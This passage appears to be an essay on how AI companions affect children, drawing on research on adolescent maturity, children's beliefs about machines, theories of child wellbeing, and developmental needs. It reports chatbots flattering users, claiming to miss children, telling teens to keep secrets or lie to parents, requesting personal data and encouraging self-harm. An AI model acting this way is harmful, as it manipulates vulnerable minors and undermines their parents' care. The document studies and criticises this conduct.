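Psychologists have tried to find out whether 16 or 18 marks anything real. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They compared two composite scores:

- Cognitive capacity, which supports reasoning in calm conditions. The tests covered working memory, verbal fluency and repeating digits backwards.
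- Psychosocial maturity, which is roughly self-restraint in the face of emotion, excitement or risk. The researchers combined a questionnaire on resisting friends' influence with three tasks: choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, learning to avoid losing decks in a card game, and pausing to plan before the first move of a puzzle.

Across the whole sample, cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity was still rising after 18. Icenogle and colleagues call this difference a "maturity gap". They propose a legal age of perhaps 16 for decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or later for decisions where those conditions could distort judgement.

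The gap is an average across countries and doesn't appear in all of them. Psychosocial maturity showed no significant relation to age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties. Cognitive capacity developed more uniformly across countries, except in Jordan. The participants were city dwellers who had answered flyers and advertisements or heard of the study by word of mouth. The researchers tested each of them once, so the age curves compare people of different ages instead of tracking the same people as they grew up.

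Later studies also found that cognitive development continues past 16. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) examined executive function, the skills people use to hold information in mind, switch between tasks and suppress impulses. According to the Masonic Institute for the Developing Brain, the study used 23 measures from more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35 and found rapid improvement between 10 and 15. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that performance kept changing between 15 and 18 and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. For *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development* (2025), researchers tested the same 1,093 young people in seven countries at 10, 14, 17 and 21. On average, their executive function improved into young adulthood, though the amount varied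 widely between individuals and between sites.

The disagreement is partly about measurement. Scores on tests of memory and fluency can level off while scores on tests of impulse control do not, and a small improvement after 16 is easier to detect in 10,000 people than in 500. Anyone, including a legislator, would be wrong to read much into the exact year.

Differences between children of the same age matter more for a companion. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* tested 141 children three times between the ages of 11 and 18 and used the results to predict each child's age. Predicted and actual age correlated at 0.71, so the scores accounted for about half of the variation in age, and the predictions came within about ten months. Age is thus a fair first guide to how a child will do on such tests, but a weaker guide to what the child will do outside them.

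### The late-night conversation

Suppose a 16-year-old writes to a companion at midnight, an hour after a break-up. On tests of reasoning she may do about as well as an adult. But she is upset and probably tired, and her friends and parents are asleep. Cohen (2016) describes adolescents as more sensitive than adults to rewards, threats and social influence, and so more likely to make bad decisions when these are present. The UCLA Center for the Developing Adolescent's *What Is Unique About Adolescent Decision Making* adds that stress can impair adolescents' decisions more than adults', especially when they have too little time.

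Her situation is closer to the conditions for which Icenogle and colleagues propose the later age. In Medical Xpress (2009), Steinberg, one of the team, contrasted heated situations, where there is no time to talk to an adult, with medical decisions, where a teenager can weigh the options with professionals. A companion is available at midnight, but it cannot replace the adult in his example if its training makes it likely to agree with her.

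The match is imperfect because no crowd is watching her and she can put the phone down. None of these studies involved a chatbot, and even the self-restraint tasks took place in a calm two-hour session with a researcher. Tervo-Clemmens himself told Big Think, in *At what age do adolescents and teenagers begin to think like adults?*, that computerised laboratory tests do not capture well how people vary from day to day or between contexts. The laboratory findings plausibly apply to her using a chatbot in her bedroom, but nobody has tested this directly.

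If it holds, the same girl can be less capable of making a decision on Friday night than on Saturday afternoon. Developers can change the conditions in which she decides. A companion could help her write to her former boyfriend and suggest that she reread the message in the morning. It could also refuse to let her change important settings, such as who receives emergency alerts, during a distressed conversation.

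### Understanding what a companion is

In nearly every conversation with a companion, it matters whether a child can understand what the companion is. The child doesn't need the correct theory of machine minds, since philosophers dispute whether an AI system could ever have experiences. The practical facts are less controversial. A company runs the companion and may store what the child writes, and the companion can't come to help or be held responsible for its advice.

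Young children often believe that talking machines have thoughts and feelings. In *The Minds of Machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. The children attributed more thought and emotion to Alexa, apparently because it speaks, but mostly denied that either device could feel physical sensations.

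These beliefs weaken with age but do not disappear. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, which a researcher then put in a closet while it protested. Most of the children believed the robot was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children, but more than half still treated the robot as a social being with a mind. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so it was more responsive than the machines of its day. Current companions converse at least as fluently but have no body.

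Kurian's (2024) *"No, Alexa, No!"* argues that such beliefs make children especially vulnerable to an "empathy gap", in which a chatbot can sound caring but still respond badly to a child's needs. The title alludes to a 2021 incident in which Alexa suggested that a 10-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. The paper analyses cases and proposes safeguards, so it shows how the harm can happen but not how often.

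In a later experiment, *"I Am Here for You"* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, read two versions of a chatbot's replies to an everyday social problem. In one version, the chatbot used warm, personal language and expressed commitment; in the other, it stated plainly that it was not human. The children rated the warm version as more human-like and trustworthy, and more often preferred it, but found both about equally helpful. Those who preferred the warm version reported more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends, than the rest. Because the participants read transcripts and did not chat, the effect of months with a companion could be larger or smaller.

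This result complicates the idea that a child either has capacity or lacks it. A 13-year-old can say correctly that a companion is software and still feel guilty about logging off because it "will be lonely". A developer who writes a persona that claims to miss her adds to the confusion. It would then be unreasonable to treat her wish to stay as informed, and unfair for the company to blame her immaturity for a belief that its product encouraged.

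### What a developer can find out, and at what cost

A developer who wants to adapt a companion to a child can assess the user's age or their capacity. Age assurance establishes or estimates how old the user is, for instance from an identity document, a face scan or patterns of use. Estimating capacity means judging from the conversation whether the user understands a particular decision. Software can also guess age from the way someone writes, but that doesn't show whether they understand the decision. The Gillick test required a judgement of capacity, made by a doctor who saw the girl in person.

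Conversation is poor evidence of a child's maturity. An articulate 12-year-old may sound 16, and a 17-year-old writing in a second language may sound 12. A child who argues fluently may still lack self-restraint, which matters most in late-night conversations. A child can also paste in someone else's words or be playing a character. Lansdown gives the example of schools in Romania that placed many Roma children in special education because officials mistook weak Romanian for limited intelligence. A model that learned to recognise maturity mainly from the writing of American teenagers could repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

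Treating a capable child as incapable denies her information and choices she has a claim to, and may drive her to a product with fewer safeguards. It also harms her later because, as Lansdown argues, presuming that children lack competence deprives them of chances to acquire it. A child who is treated as capable when he isn't faces a decision he can't weigh, and may come to serious harm.

How sure a developer should be that a child is capable of a particular decision depends on the harm of being wrong in either direction. Let p be the probability that the child is capable, R the harm of restricting a capable child and T the harm of trusting an incapable one. The expected harm is (1 − p) × T from trusting the child and p × R from restricting them, so trusting is better when p is greater than T / (R + T). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 90% if misplaced trust is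 nine times worse. Nobody can measure R and T precisely, but they vary with the decision, so one maturity score for each child would be a mistake. The same child can meet the threshold for choosing a book but not for a choice about medication.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better information, which for a companion means more data about the child, such as an identity document, a facial image, school results or a running record of emotional control. The company would then hold a file on the child's immaturity that advertisers, and anyone wishing to manipulate the child, would find valuable. Children whom the system would have classified correctly without the extra data would lose privacy too.

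For some decisions, a simpler method is to check whether the child understands the choice. Before saving a sensitive disclosure, for example, a companion could explain in two sentences who will be able to read it and ask the child to restate this in their own words. This resembles what a doctor does under Gillick, and the developer can discard the answer afterwards. A clever child can repeat the explanation without understanding it, so the method suits only modest risks. Often, a companion can also give the child the information and make it easy to involve an adult, which avoids a choice between trust and restriction.

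### The same request at 9, 13 and 17

Three girls might each send an AI companion the same message at eleven at night: "Help me tell my best friend we're not friends any more. I want to send it now."

The 9-year-old is younger than anyone in Icenogle's sample, and many children her age think a talking machine has feelings. She may take its help as a sign that it is on her side. The companion should remind her that it is a computer program, let her say what happened, and encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts before she sends anything. Writing the message for her would probably give her more responsibility than she can handle.

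A 13-year-old's reasoning is improving quickly, and a little help makes a big difference. The companion could ask what she wants her friend to understand and how the friend is likely to react, help her draft the message, and suggest waiting until after school to send it. If she still wants to send it, the choice should normally be hers, since the stakes are moderate and friends can make up.

The 17-year-old reasons much as an adult does. The companion can help with the wording and mention once that it is late, but repeating the reminder would be patronising.

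The companion should revise these answers if what the girls say next warrants it. If the 13-year-old explains that her friend has been sharing private photographs of her, she has a strong reason to end the friendship and also needs an adult's help. If the 17-year-old mentions that she has been drinking, waiting until morning becomes much better advice. The companion should start from a girl's age and adjust to what she tells it, but when the possible harm is serious, it should take less to make the companion more cautious than to make it more trusting.

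The developer often won't know which girl is writing. The reply suited to the 13-year-old would also work fairly well for the 17-year-old, because a suggestion to wait would do her almost no harm, but it would work less well for the 9-year-old. For a request like this one, a rough check that separates young children from teenagers is therefore more useful than an intrusive attempt to distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old. The developer couldn't learn from either check whether the girl's life would go better without the friend.

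## Theories of what makes a child's life go well

Whether a girl's life would go better without a particular friend depends on what the friend is like and on what it means for a life to go better. Philosophers of wellbeing study the second question. They ask what is good for a person in itself, unlike money or a vaccination, which are good for what they lead to. Until recently they wrote almost entirely about adults. In *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, Anthony Skelton (2015) tested the main theories against what people believe, on reflection, about how young children fare. This test is fallible because such beliefs vary between cultures, but it is hard to see what could replace it.

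A single case makes the theories easier to compare. Ruth is 12 and has no close friends. She talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening and is happy while she does. She believes that it cares about her. We will assume that it doesn't and, for now, that the hour has no effect on the rest of her life. The second assumption is unrealistic, but it lets us separate what the hour is worth to her in itself from what it causes.

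### Hedonism

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and nothing else matters in itself. The theory suits small children fairly well, because it explains why adults should relieve a child's pain and why friends and games matter so much, since both reliably bring pleasure. Wayne Sumner rejects hedonism but proposes a broader, related theory for young children, in which wellbeing consists in finding one's life satisfying. On this theory, quiet contentment makes a child's life go better and feeling glum makes it go worse, even if she is in no pain. Skelton prefers Sumner's theory, partly because it gives some weight to the child's own judgement of how she feels.

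The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Skelton imagines a child in this machine. The child would seem to have loving parents and close friends, and would never find out that they weren't real. If happiness were all that mattered for her, her real parents would have a strong reason to plug her in, and would feel torn between this reason and their duty to raise her themselves. Except in rare cases, parents would not feel this conflict. Skelton concludes that they want their child to have real relationships and real play for her own sake.

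Hedonists have two replies. One is that friendship and play produce happiness so dependably that people have come to treat them as good in themselves. Skelton answers by comparing an afternoon spent playing with friends to one spent watching television. Even if both were equally happy and had equal effects on later happiness, most people would think the first was better for the child. The other reply is that habit, culture and evolution shaped these intuitions, so nobody should trust them. But the same forces shaped the intuition that happiness is good, which has an obvious evolutionary function. This answer leaves the dispute unresolved, since it doesn't show that the intuition about the machine is reliable.

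For a hedonist, Ruth's hour with the companion is worth as much as an equally happy hour with a classmate. If she learned what the companion was and enjoyed it just as much, her welfare would not change. If the truth upset her, she would be worse off, so a hedonist would have some reason not to tell her.

The machine objection does not apply to unpleasant illusions. Skelton notes that illusory unhappiness seems as bad for a person as real unhappiness. If Ruth lies awake because the companion claimed to be sad when she logged off, her distress is bad for her even though the companion felt no sadness.

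### Desire satisfaction

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when more of the person's desires are fulfilled than frustrated, with strong desires counting for more. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. Skelton calls this by far the most popular theory among utilitarians. It is attractive because it leaves people with authority over what is good for them.

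According to this theory, how well off Ruth is depends on exactly what she wants. If she wants the companion to care about her, her desire goes unmet every evening, however happy she is. If she wants to talk over her day with something that answers sensibly, she gets what she wants. She may well want both. If she knew what the companion was, she might stop wanting its affection and want only the conversation. She would then be better off, even if she enjoyed the conversation slightly less. Or she might still want its affection, knowing that she could not have it.

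Skelton objects that young children have too few desires to cover everything that matters to their wellbeing. A toddler has no wish to stay in contact with reality, but she would be no better off in the experience machine. The objection is weaker for a 12-year-old, who can want real friends. But a lonely child may stop hoping for friends and then stop wanting them, and under the desire theory, lacking them would no longer count as a loss.

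Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Richard Brandt counts a desire only if it would survive the person's repeated, vivid consideration of all the relevant facts. Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of the person would want for the person as she actually is. Developers who defer to what an adult user would endorse on reflection rely on a similar idea. Skelton argues that neither version works for young children. Brandt assumes that the person already has a reasonably developed set of values for reflection to uncover, but a child's values are still forming. Railton's fully informed version of a child would have to know so much that she would no longer think like a child, and she might care more about the future adult than about the child. A 30-year-old Ruth might want her 12-year-old self to spend the evenings on algebra.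 That could be good advice, but it doesn't show how well the child's life is going now.

### Objective lists

An objective-list theory names things that are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. This makes sense of much of what parents do, such as sending a reluctant child to school. Skelton (2018), in *Children and Well-Being*, sets out three lists made for children. The right-hand column shows how they apply to Ruth.

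| Philosopher | What is good for a child | What Ruth's hour supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Samantha Brennan | Unstructured, imaginative play; relationships with children and adults; chances to contribute to household and community; time outdoors; physical affection; physical activity and sport; bodily pleasure; music and art; emotional wellbeing; physical wellbeing and health | Some emotional wellbeing, and imaginative play if they make things up together |
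| Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift | Physical needs such as food, shelter and health care; the reflective abilities that autonomy requires; managing emotions and connecting emotionally with others; understanding and following the basic demands of morality; enjoying childhood, which includes being carefree and sexually innocent | Enjoyment, and possibly some help with managing her emotions |
| David Wendler | Biological needs such as food, water and sleep; contentment and freedom from suffering; meaningful relationships, including those with people, animals and projects; the child's own preferences, hopes and goals | Contentment and some of her preferences |

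Unlike the other two, Wendler's list raises the question of whether a child can have a meaningful relationship with an AI companion, as she might with a hamster or a model railway. She probably can if she treats the companion as a character she is helping to invent. But Ruth mistakenly thinks she has a relationship with someone who cares about her.

On all three lists, Ruth's evening is good in some ways but lacks important goods, chiefly the company of other children. Learning the truth would not supply these goods, but it might still help her, because a list can include knowledge. *Children's Prudential Value*, a later chapter by Skelton, gives the example of a false belief that might be bad for a child in itself even if she enjoys it. A list theorist would still worry more about the goods Ruth lacks than about what she believes.

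The main objection to list theories is that something can hardly be good for a child if she feels nothing for it. Skelton's 2015 chapter describes a girl who loves ice hockey, works hard at it, and finally makes the top team, where she feels nothing. To Skelton, it seems wrong to say that she is faring well. Someone who urged her to continue could appeal to her duty to her teammates or to the value of achievement, but not sincerely to her wellbeing. A list theorist could reply that playing well still does her a little good. People's intuitions probably differ, and the example is less decisive than Skelton suggests, because the girl also lacks happiness, which most lists include.

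### Hybrid theories

A hybrid theory requires both an objectively good thing and a positive attitude to it. Richard Kraut's version, which he calls developmentalism, applies to people of all ages. Skelton quotes him as saying that a flourishing person "possesses, develops, and enjoys the exercise of" cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical powers. Skelton's own theory, meant for young children, is that wellbeing consists in happiness taken in three kinds of activity that are worth being happy about:

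- intellectual activity, which includes curiosity, learning and making art;
- loving and valuable relationships, both with adults and with other children;
- play, especially when it is spontaneous and has no further purpose.

Hybrid theories can explain both the experience machine, where the activities are missing, and the hockey player, who lacks happiness, but they have trouble with simpler cases. A child who enjoys the sun on her face seems slightly better off for it, though she is not learning, playing or relating to anyone. A stimulating relationship with a teacher also seems to do a child some good even if she takes no happiness in it. In 2015 Skelton conceded that happiness alone can be enough for a low form of wellbeing, which he called "low fare", as opposed to the "full fare" of happiness in something worthwhile. By 2018 he acknowledged that if each half of the hybrid has some value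 alone, the theory is hard to distinguish from a list that includes happiness, and that list theories might be the most promising for children. In *Children's Prudential Value* he describes a stricter hybrid, in which happiness without a worthwhile object has only instrumental value, but he doesn't decide between the theories.

Skelton gives an example close to Ruth's case, in which a girl is very happy because she believes her classmates love her, but they mock her whenever she leaves the room. He holds that her happiness does her some good, though much less than if they were truly her friends. Ruth's situation is better because nobody is mocking her. But a companion fits neither of the valuable relationships Skelton describes. An adult who is close to a child should deeply desire to love and support her for her own sake, and friendships between children should involve cooperation that benefits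 both of them. Skelton allows that a loving adult need not be completely candid with a child. This would excuse a grandmother who keeps an illness to herself, but not a developer who withholds information, because the product only simulates the love that would justify doing so.

The verdict therefore depends on what Ruth is happy about. If she enjoys the detective story she and the companion are writing, her happiness comes from play and intellectual activity, and the hour counts fully. If she enjoys being loved, it counts for less. She may enjoy both in the same hour. For Kraut, the verdict depends on whether she is exercising her powers, including social ones such as explaining herself and imagining another point of view. She may be exercising some of them, whatever she believes about the companion.

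A hybrid theorist would expect learning the truth to change both how happy Ruth is and how much her happiness is worth. A child can enjoy a puppet show while knowing that a person is moving the puppet. If Ruth came to enjoy the companion in the same way, as a sort of game, she might be somewhat less happy but still better off, because she would be enjoying something worthwhile.

### One theory for all ages, or a separate one for children

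Skelton and Kraut also disagree about whether children need a theory of their own. Skelton's case that they do runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of wellbeing should fit people's considered judgements about the individuals it covers.
2. Leading theories of adult wellbeing rely on things that young children lack, such as life plans, settled values or autonomy.
3. Young children's lives can nevertheless go well or badly.
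4. Those theories are therefore false of young children.
5. A theory can be false of young children and still true of adults, because it need not cover everyone.
6. So children and adults may well need different theories.

Aristotle would have rejected the third premise. He thought wellbeing consists in virtuous activity, which a boy is not yet capable of, and that people who call a boy happy are congratulating him on his prospects. Skelton replies that there may be more than one way for a life to go well. He adds that a child's life can go badly during an illness even when her prospects are excellent.

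Eden Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, attacks the fifth step. He calls a theory sophisticated if it applies only to those with complex psychological capacities. His argument starts from newborn babies:

1. No sophisticated theory is true of newborns, who lack the capacities.
2. Suppose that a sophisticated theory is true of adults.
3. Someone could then go from very high wellbeing to none, or to a negative level, merely by gaining a capacity.
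4. Gaining a capacity cannot plausibly have this effect.
5. So no sophisticated theory is true of adults either.

If adult wellbeing consisted only in the success of life plans, a contented, well-loved child would lose all her wellbeing on the day she became able to form such plans but hadn't yet formed any, although nothing else in her life had changed. Lin concludes that the right theory for adults needs only simple capacities. He argues more generally in *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) that if a theory is false of newborns, this may be reason enough to reject it, even if its author meant it only for adults. In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) he extends the claim to every being that has wellbeing.

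In *Is children's wellbeing different from adults' wellbeing?*, Cormier and Rossi (2020) argue that the same theory of wellbeing applies to children and adults. They distinguish a list of things that are good for someone from the explanation of why those things are good. If free play is good for a child and a career is good for her mother, only the lists differ. One explanation could cover both, just as a desire theorist can say that chess is good for one person and sailing for another because each wants it. They also reject a sharp division between children's and adults' wellbeing based on their capacities. If exercising a fully developed ability is good in itself, they argue, so is exercising it while it is still developing. Autonomy or practical reasoning could then be part of a child's good from the time it first appears.

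Lin's argument works well against theories that make welfare depend entirely on a sophisticated capacity. It has less force against a theory that counts happiness, play and relationships throughout life and adds self-direction as the child becomes capable of it. Skelton's position allows for such a theory, since he means his account only for children who are not yet properly autonomous and says that a theory for older children should include agency among its core elements. For Ruth, who is in between, the two sides would probably recommend much the same thing. The disagreement matters more at the beginning and end of childhood, because a developer who adopted a separate theory for minors would have to explain why what is good for a user changed when she turned eighteen.

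### Goods of childhood

Several philosophers, including Colin Macleod and Brennan, argue that some things are good for a child whether or not they benefit the adult she will become. Macleod's examples include adventure, aesthetic exploration and a secure and loving family. On this view, a summer of building dens would be good for a child even if it taught her nothing and was, in Macleod's phrase, "developmentally inert".

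A bolder claim is that some goods are special to childhood, because only children can enjoy them or because adults find them much harder to reach. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, defends this with evidence from psychology. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people ignore whatever is irrelevant to a task, is still developing in children. This makes them worse than adults at carrying out a task and may make them better at imagining and exploring. Children can therefore get more than adults from unstructured time, freedom from worry and free play with other children. If she is right, success in adult life can't fully make up for missing these goods. Some of the abilities she describes fade from puberty onwards, so Ruth may not have many years left to use them.

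Skelton thinks Gheaus's bolder claim, that some goods are special to childhood, is unnecessary. To show that childhood is more than preparation for adulthood, it is enough that some things are good for children in themselves, even if they are also good for adults. This seems right, though Gheaus's claim would add urgency, because children who missed these special goods could not make up for them as adults.

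Patrick Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, asks how childhood compares with adulthood for the person living it. He imagines two people. Erin takes pills that keep her a child in body and mind, and at 55 she is still a well-cared-for child. Dane takes pills that make him a fully grown man at 6. Many people feel that both have been harmed. This is puzzling, because if one stage of life is better than the other, either Erin or Dane should have benefited.

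Tomlin thinks the answer depends on whether the same standard of wellbeing applies to childhood and adulthood. If it does, children are saplings, smaller and weaker versions of adults. By adult standards they do badly, because other people control almost everything they do and they cry a great deal, and about things that don't matter. In one of his examples, a boy cries because his parents told him that his dinosaur was blue. If different standards apply, children are caterpillars, a different kind of being from the butterflies they become. The two stages then can't be compared on a common scale, so neither Erin nor Dane is necessarily worse off.

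Tomlin leans towards the caterpillar view, but it has a serious drawback. Parents constantly weigh a child's enjoyment now against her prospects later, for example when they insist on piano practice. Without a common scale, they could not say whether any such trade-off was good or bad for her overall. Tomlin tries to preserve the intuition about Erin by suggesting that getting better at things is itself a good of childhood, so someone who keeps her as she is gives her a bad childhood. This suggestion is plausible even without his metaphor, and it would count against a companion that had the same comforting conversation with Ruth every night for three years.

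A natural compromise is that the best life includes both childhood and adulthood, and Gheaus favours a version of this view. Tomlin suspects that the view only reflects people's fondness for what is normal. He asks whether anyone would want to add a childlike decade to the end of life if humans lived entirely as adults.

### Is childhood bad for children?

Sarah Hannan goes further than Tomlin and argues that childhood is, on balance, bad for children. Skelton reports in *Children and Well-Being* that Hannan first disputes the goods supposedly special to childhood. Sexual innocence can leave a child open to exploitation, and being carefree about school can ruin her education. Easy trust is dangerous because "children are simply predisposed to this sort of affection", whether or not the other person deserves it. Hannan then lists four evils that come with being a child: poor practical reasoning,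 no stable set of values, domination by others, and extreme vulnerability. She holds that these outweigh any goods children enjoy, including play.

Skelton replies that Hannan's four evils are odd things to call evils in themselves. People who pity children in a war think of their pain, fear and broken relationships, and hardly of their weak practical reasoning. He describes a boy with loving parents and a good friend, absorbed in a game the two boys invented. It is hard to believe that this boy's life is going badly because he can't earn money or cook dinner. The four evils look more like obstacles to a good life, and they shrink as children grow. Hannan's conclusion depends most on her claim that these evils always outweigh the goods, and Skelton finds no argument for that claim.

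Gheaus's point about trust holds even if her conclusion is wrong. She reports Brighouse and Swift's view that children's readiness to confide makes an unusual kind of intimacy possible, at least with people who deserve their trust. She is unsure whether this readiness comes from immaturity or merely from not having been hurt yet. Either way, Ruth trusts the companion in a way that would be valuable with a loving aunt, but the companion cannot return that trust.

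Hannan also thinks it is bad for children that their happiness is fragile, because it could easily have gone wrong and they could have done nothing to prevent that. Tomlin gives this idea some support in *The Value of Childhood* (2018), suggesting that it may be better to be able to flourish in many different circumstances. Skelton replies that fragility threatens wellbeing but does not itself reduce it. Ruth faces this threat because her happiest hour depends on a company that can change the character or withdraw it, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

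### What a designer should protect, and where a designer has to choose

Skelton observes that the theories tend to recommend similar things in practice. Even a hedonist, who counts only happiness as good, will usually favour friendship, learning and play, because they make children happy. A designer can therefore act on these matters without deciding which theory is right. Every theory gives a reason not to make Ruth anxious or guilty, so a companion should not claim to miss her. Every theory also gives some reason to protect her chances of making friends, whether because friendship is good in itself, because she wants friends, or because they would make her happier. This favours a companion that lets her go at once when a classmate calls, and that is good at games and odd questions as well as at sympathy.

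The theories also largely agree that taking the companion away could harm Ruth. Skelton accepts that even the experience machine would be better for a child if every other option lacked happiness or brought only suffering. If Ruth would otherwise spend the hour crying in her room, spending it with the companion is better for her. The companion may not be better than an hour at a youth club where she might make a friend, and that depends partly on evidence about loneliness and friendship.

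The theories have different implications if Ruth asks the companion whether it loves her. A hedonist might approve of a comforting yes, provided that she never found out and it did no harm later. The truth is better for her on Skelton's hybrid theory and on any list that includes knowledge. It is also better on a desire theory if she wants real affection, because a yes would leave that desire unfulfilled. It is probably best to prevent her from coming to believe that the companion loves her, by making it open about what it is from the first conversation and still fun to talk to. If children enjoyed such a companion nearly as much, they would lose little by a hedonist's standard and avoid a serious harm by the standards of the other theories. But honesty may reduce happiness most for children like Ruth, since the children who preferred the warm chatbot in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment tended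 to have poorer relationships.

A designer must also decide how hard a companion should push a child towards things she doesn't enjoy. Suppose Ruth tries a drama club and hates it. If an objective list theory counts time with other children as a good, the club may be good for her anyway. On a hybrid theory, it does little or nothing for her unless she starts to like it. A companion could encourage her to go a few more times in case she comes to like it, ask how it went, and drop the subject if she is still miserable.

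The hardest choice is between a good childhood and good preparation for adult life. Gheaus gives the example of a parent who fills all of a child's free time with educational activities. Someone who thinks of childhood mainly as preparation may consider this excellent parenting, while someone who believes childhood has special goods thinks the child is losing something she can't get back. They would also disagree about a companion that turned Ruth's detective story into a spelling lesson every evening. A developer could measure any improvement in her spelling much more easily than the loss of the story.

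## Developmental needs that a companion can meet or frustrate

The hour that Ruth, the 12-year-old, spends talking to a companion every evening would have some effect on the rest of her life, although it was simpler to assume that it had none. It takes time from homework, sleep or other children, and what she gets used to during it may change how she treats people. To judge these effects, a designer needs to know what a 12-year-old is learning and what she needs in order to learn it.

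### Needs, wants and risks

A developmental need is an experience or condition that a child requires at a given stage to develop an ability or form a relationship. A want is something the child would like, and a risk is a chance of harm. After a quarrel, a 13-year-old may want to hear that she was right, but she needs practice in making up. She faces a risk if the companion she complains to asks for her address.

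Product teams can easily confuse what children want, what they need, and what keeps them safe. Teenagers like having someone to talk to at any hour, and a team might mistake this for a need. A team might also assume that removing every risk it can think of provides for children's needs, but a companion that never said anything dangerous could still fill the afternoons in which a child would have made friends.

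The experts consulted for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) described an adolescent's wellbeing as a set of capacities, such as learning social norms from honest feedback, forming an identity, judging for oneself and tolerating frustration. This definition is useful to designers, who can check whether a child is acquiring these capacities. On its own it would be too narrow, because it treats a teenager's life mainly as preparation for adulthood.

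Survey researchers have measured risks more often than needs. In a *Journal of Adolescence* study, the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 3,466 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful interaction with chatbots. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 47.1% reported at least one of these harms. Nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured. In their review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) add that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The 13-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers did, although they were about as likely to use chatbots.

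The university describes the 47.1% figure both as a share of chatbot users and as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. About 60% had used a chatbot, so the share of all those surveyed who had encountered one of these harms could be 28% or 47%. The researchers also relied on teenagers' own accounts of what a chatbot had "encouraged". Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, but they also reported every motive for using chatbots more often, so some of them may just have ticked more boxes. Even a fraction of the reported rate of encouragement to self-harm would be alarming, but designers could learn from it only what a companion must not do.

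### Secure attachment to carers

Attachment is the bond through which a child seeks comfort and protection from particular adults. According to the theory that John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed from the 1950s, a child whose carer reliably responds to distress learns to expect help, and explores more confidently because there is someone to go back to. The need is greatest before school age. Teenagers turn more to their friends, but most still want a parent when something goes badly wrong.

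A companion can't be a child's carer, because it can't pick up a crying toddler and won't notice that a 10-year-old has stopped eating. But it can affect how often a child goes to a carer. When a boy tells his father about a fear and is comforted, he learns that telling his father helps, and his father learns what he is afraid of. If a companion takes over the comforting because it is quicker and never tired, neither of them learns this. But a companion can also help the boy work out how to tell his father that he is being bullied.

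Some companions have interfered in children's relationships with their parents. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The interviewees saw excerpts from conversations that Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 had donated. In one excerpt, a character told the user, "Don't tell anyone." In another, a character encouraged lying to parents.

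The evidence that companions weaken children's bonds with their parents is weak. In Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment with transcripts of a warm and a plainly non-human chatbot, parents of the children who preferred the warm one rated their family relationships about 5 points lower than parents of those who preferred the plain one, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Reading a transcript can't have damaged the relationships. Earlier use of companions might have, since 58% of the children had tried a companion app, but the difference remained when the researchers controlled for this. More likely, children who get less warmth at home are more attracted to it in a chatbot. The youngest participants were 11, so the experiment provides little evidence about the years when attachment matters most.

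### Friendship, disagreement and repair

From about age 6, and especially between 10 and 17, children learn things from friends that adults can't easily teach, because a friend is an equal who can take offence or leave. Neugnot-Cerioli describes how children learn when a friend's reaction doesn't match what they expected. If a girl teases a friend expecting a laugh and the friend goes quiet, she has to revise her idea of the friend or the joke, hold back the next joke and find a way to apologise.

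A companion trained on users' approval would probably respond approvingly to what a minor says. Nagata and colleagues report that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced of their own position in a personal conflict and less willing to accept responsibility. The participants were probably adults, but there is no obvious reason teenagers would be more resistant.

Researchers have proposed two ways companions could affect friendship. The practice hypothesis is that a shy child who rehearses conversations with a companion finds real ones less frightening and so has more of them. The displacement hypothesis is that the child gives the companion time and effort that would otherwise go to other people. A child might also see friends as often as before but take every difficult matter to the companion, which would be a subtler form of displacement.

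Some of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed valued a place where teenagers could practise emotional conversations without fear of embarrassment or of hurting anyone. Others thought teenagers have to learn to handle that fear, and that a companion's "perfect responses" give them no experience of working through a conflict. Text also leaves out facial expressions and tone of voice. Rehearsal therefore probably helps most with an opening line, such as asking to join a game, and least with what follows the other child's answer. The main support for the idea that practising with a companion helps minors is still teenagers' own reports to Robb and Mann of using practised skills in real life.

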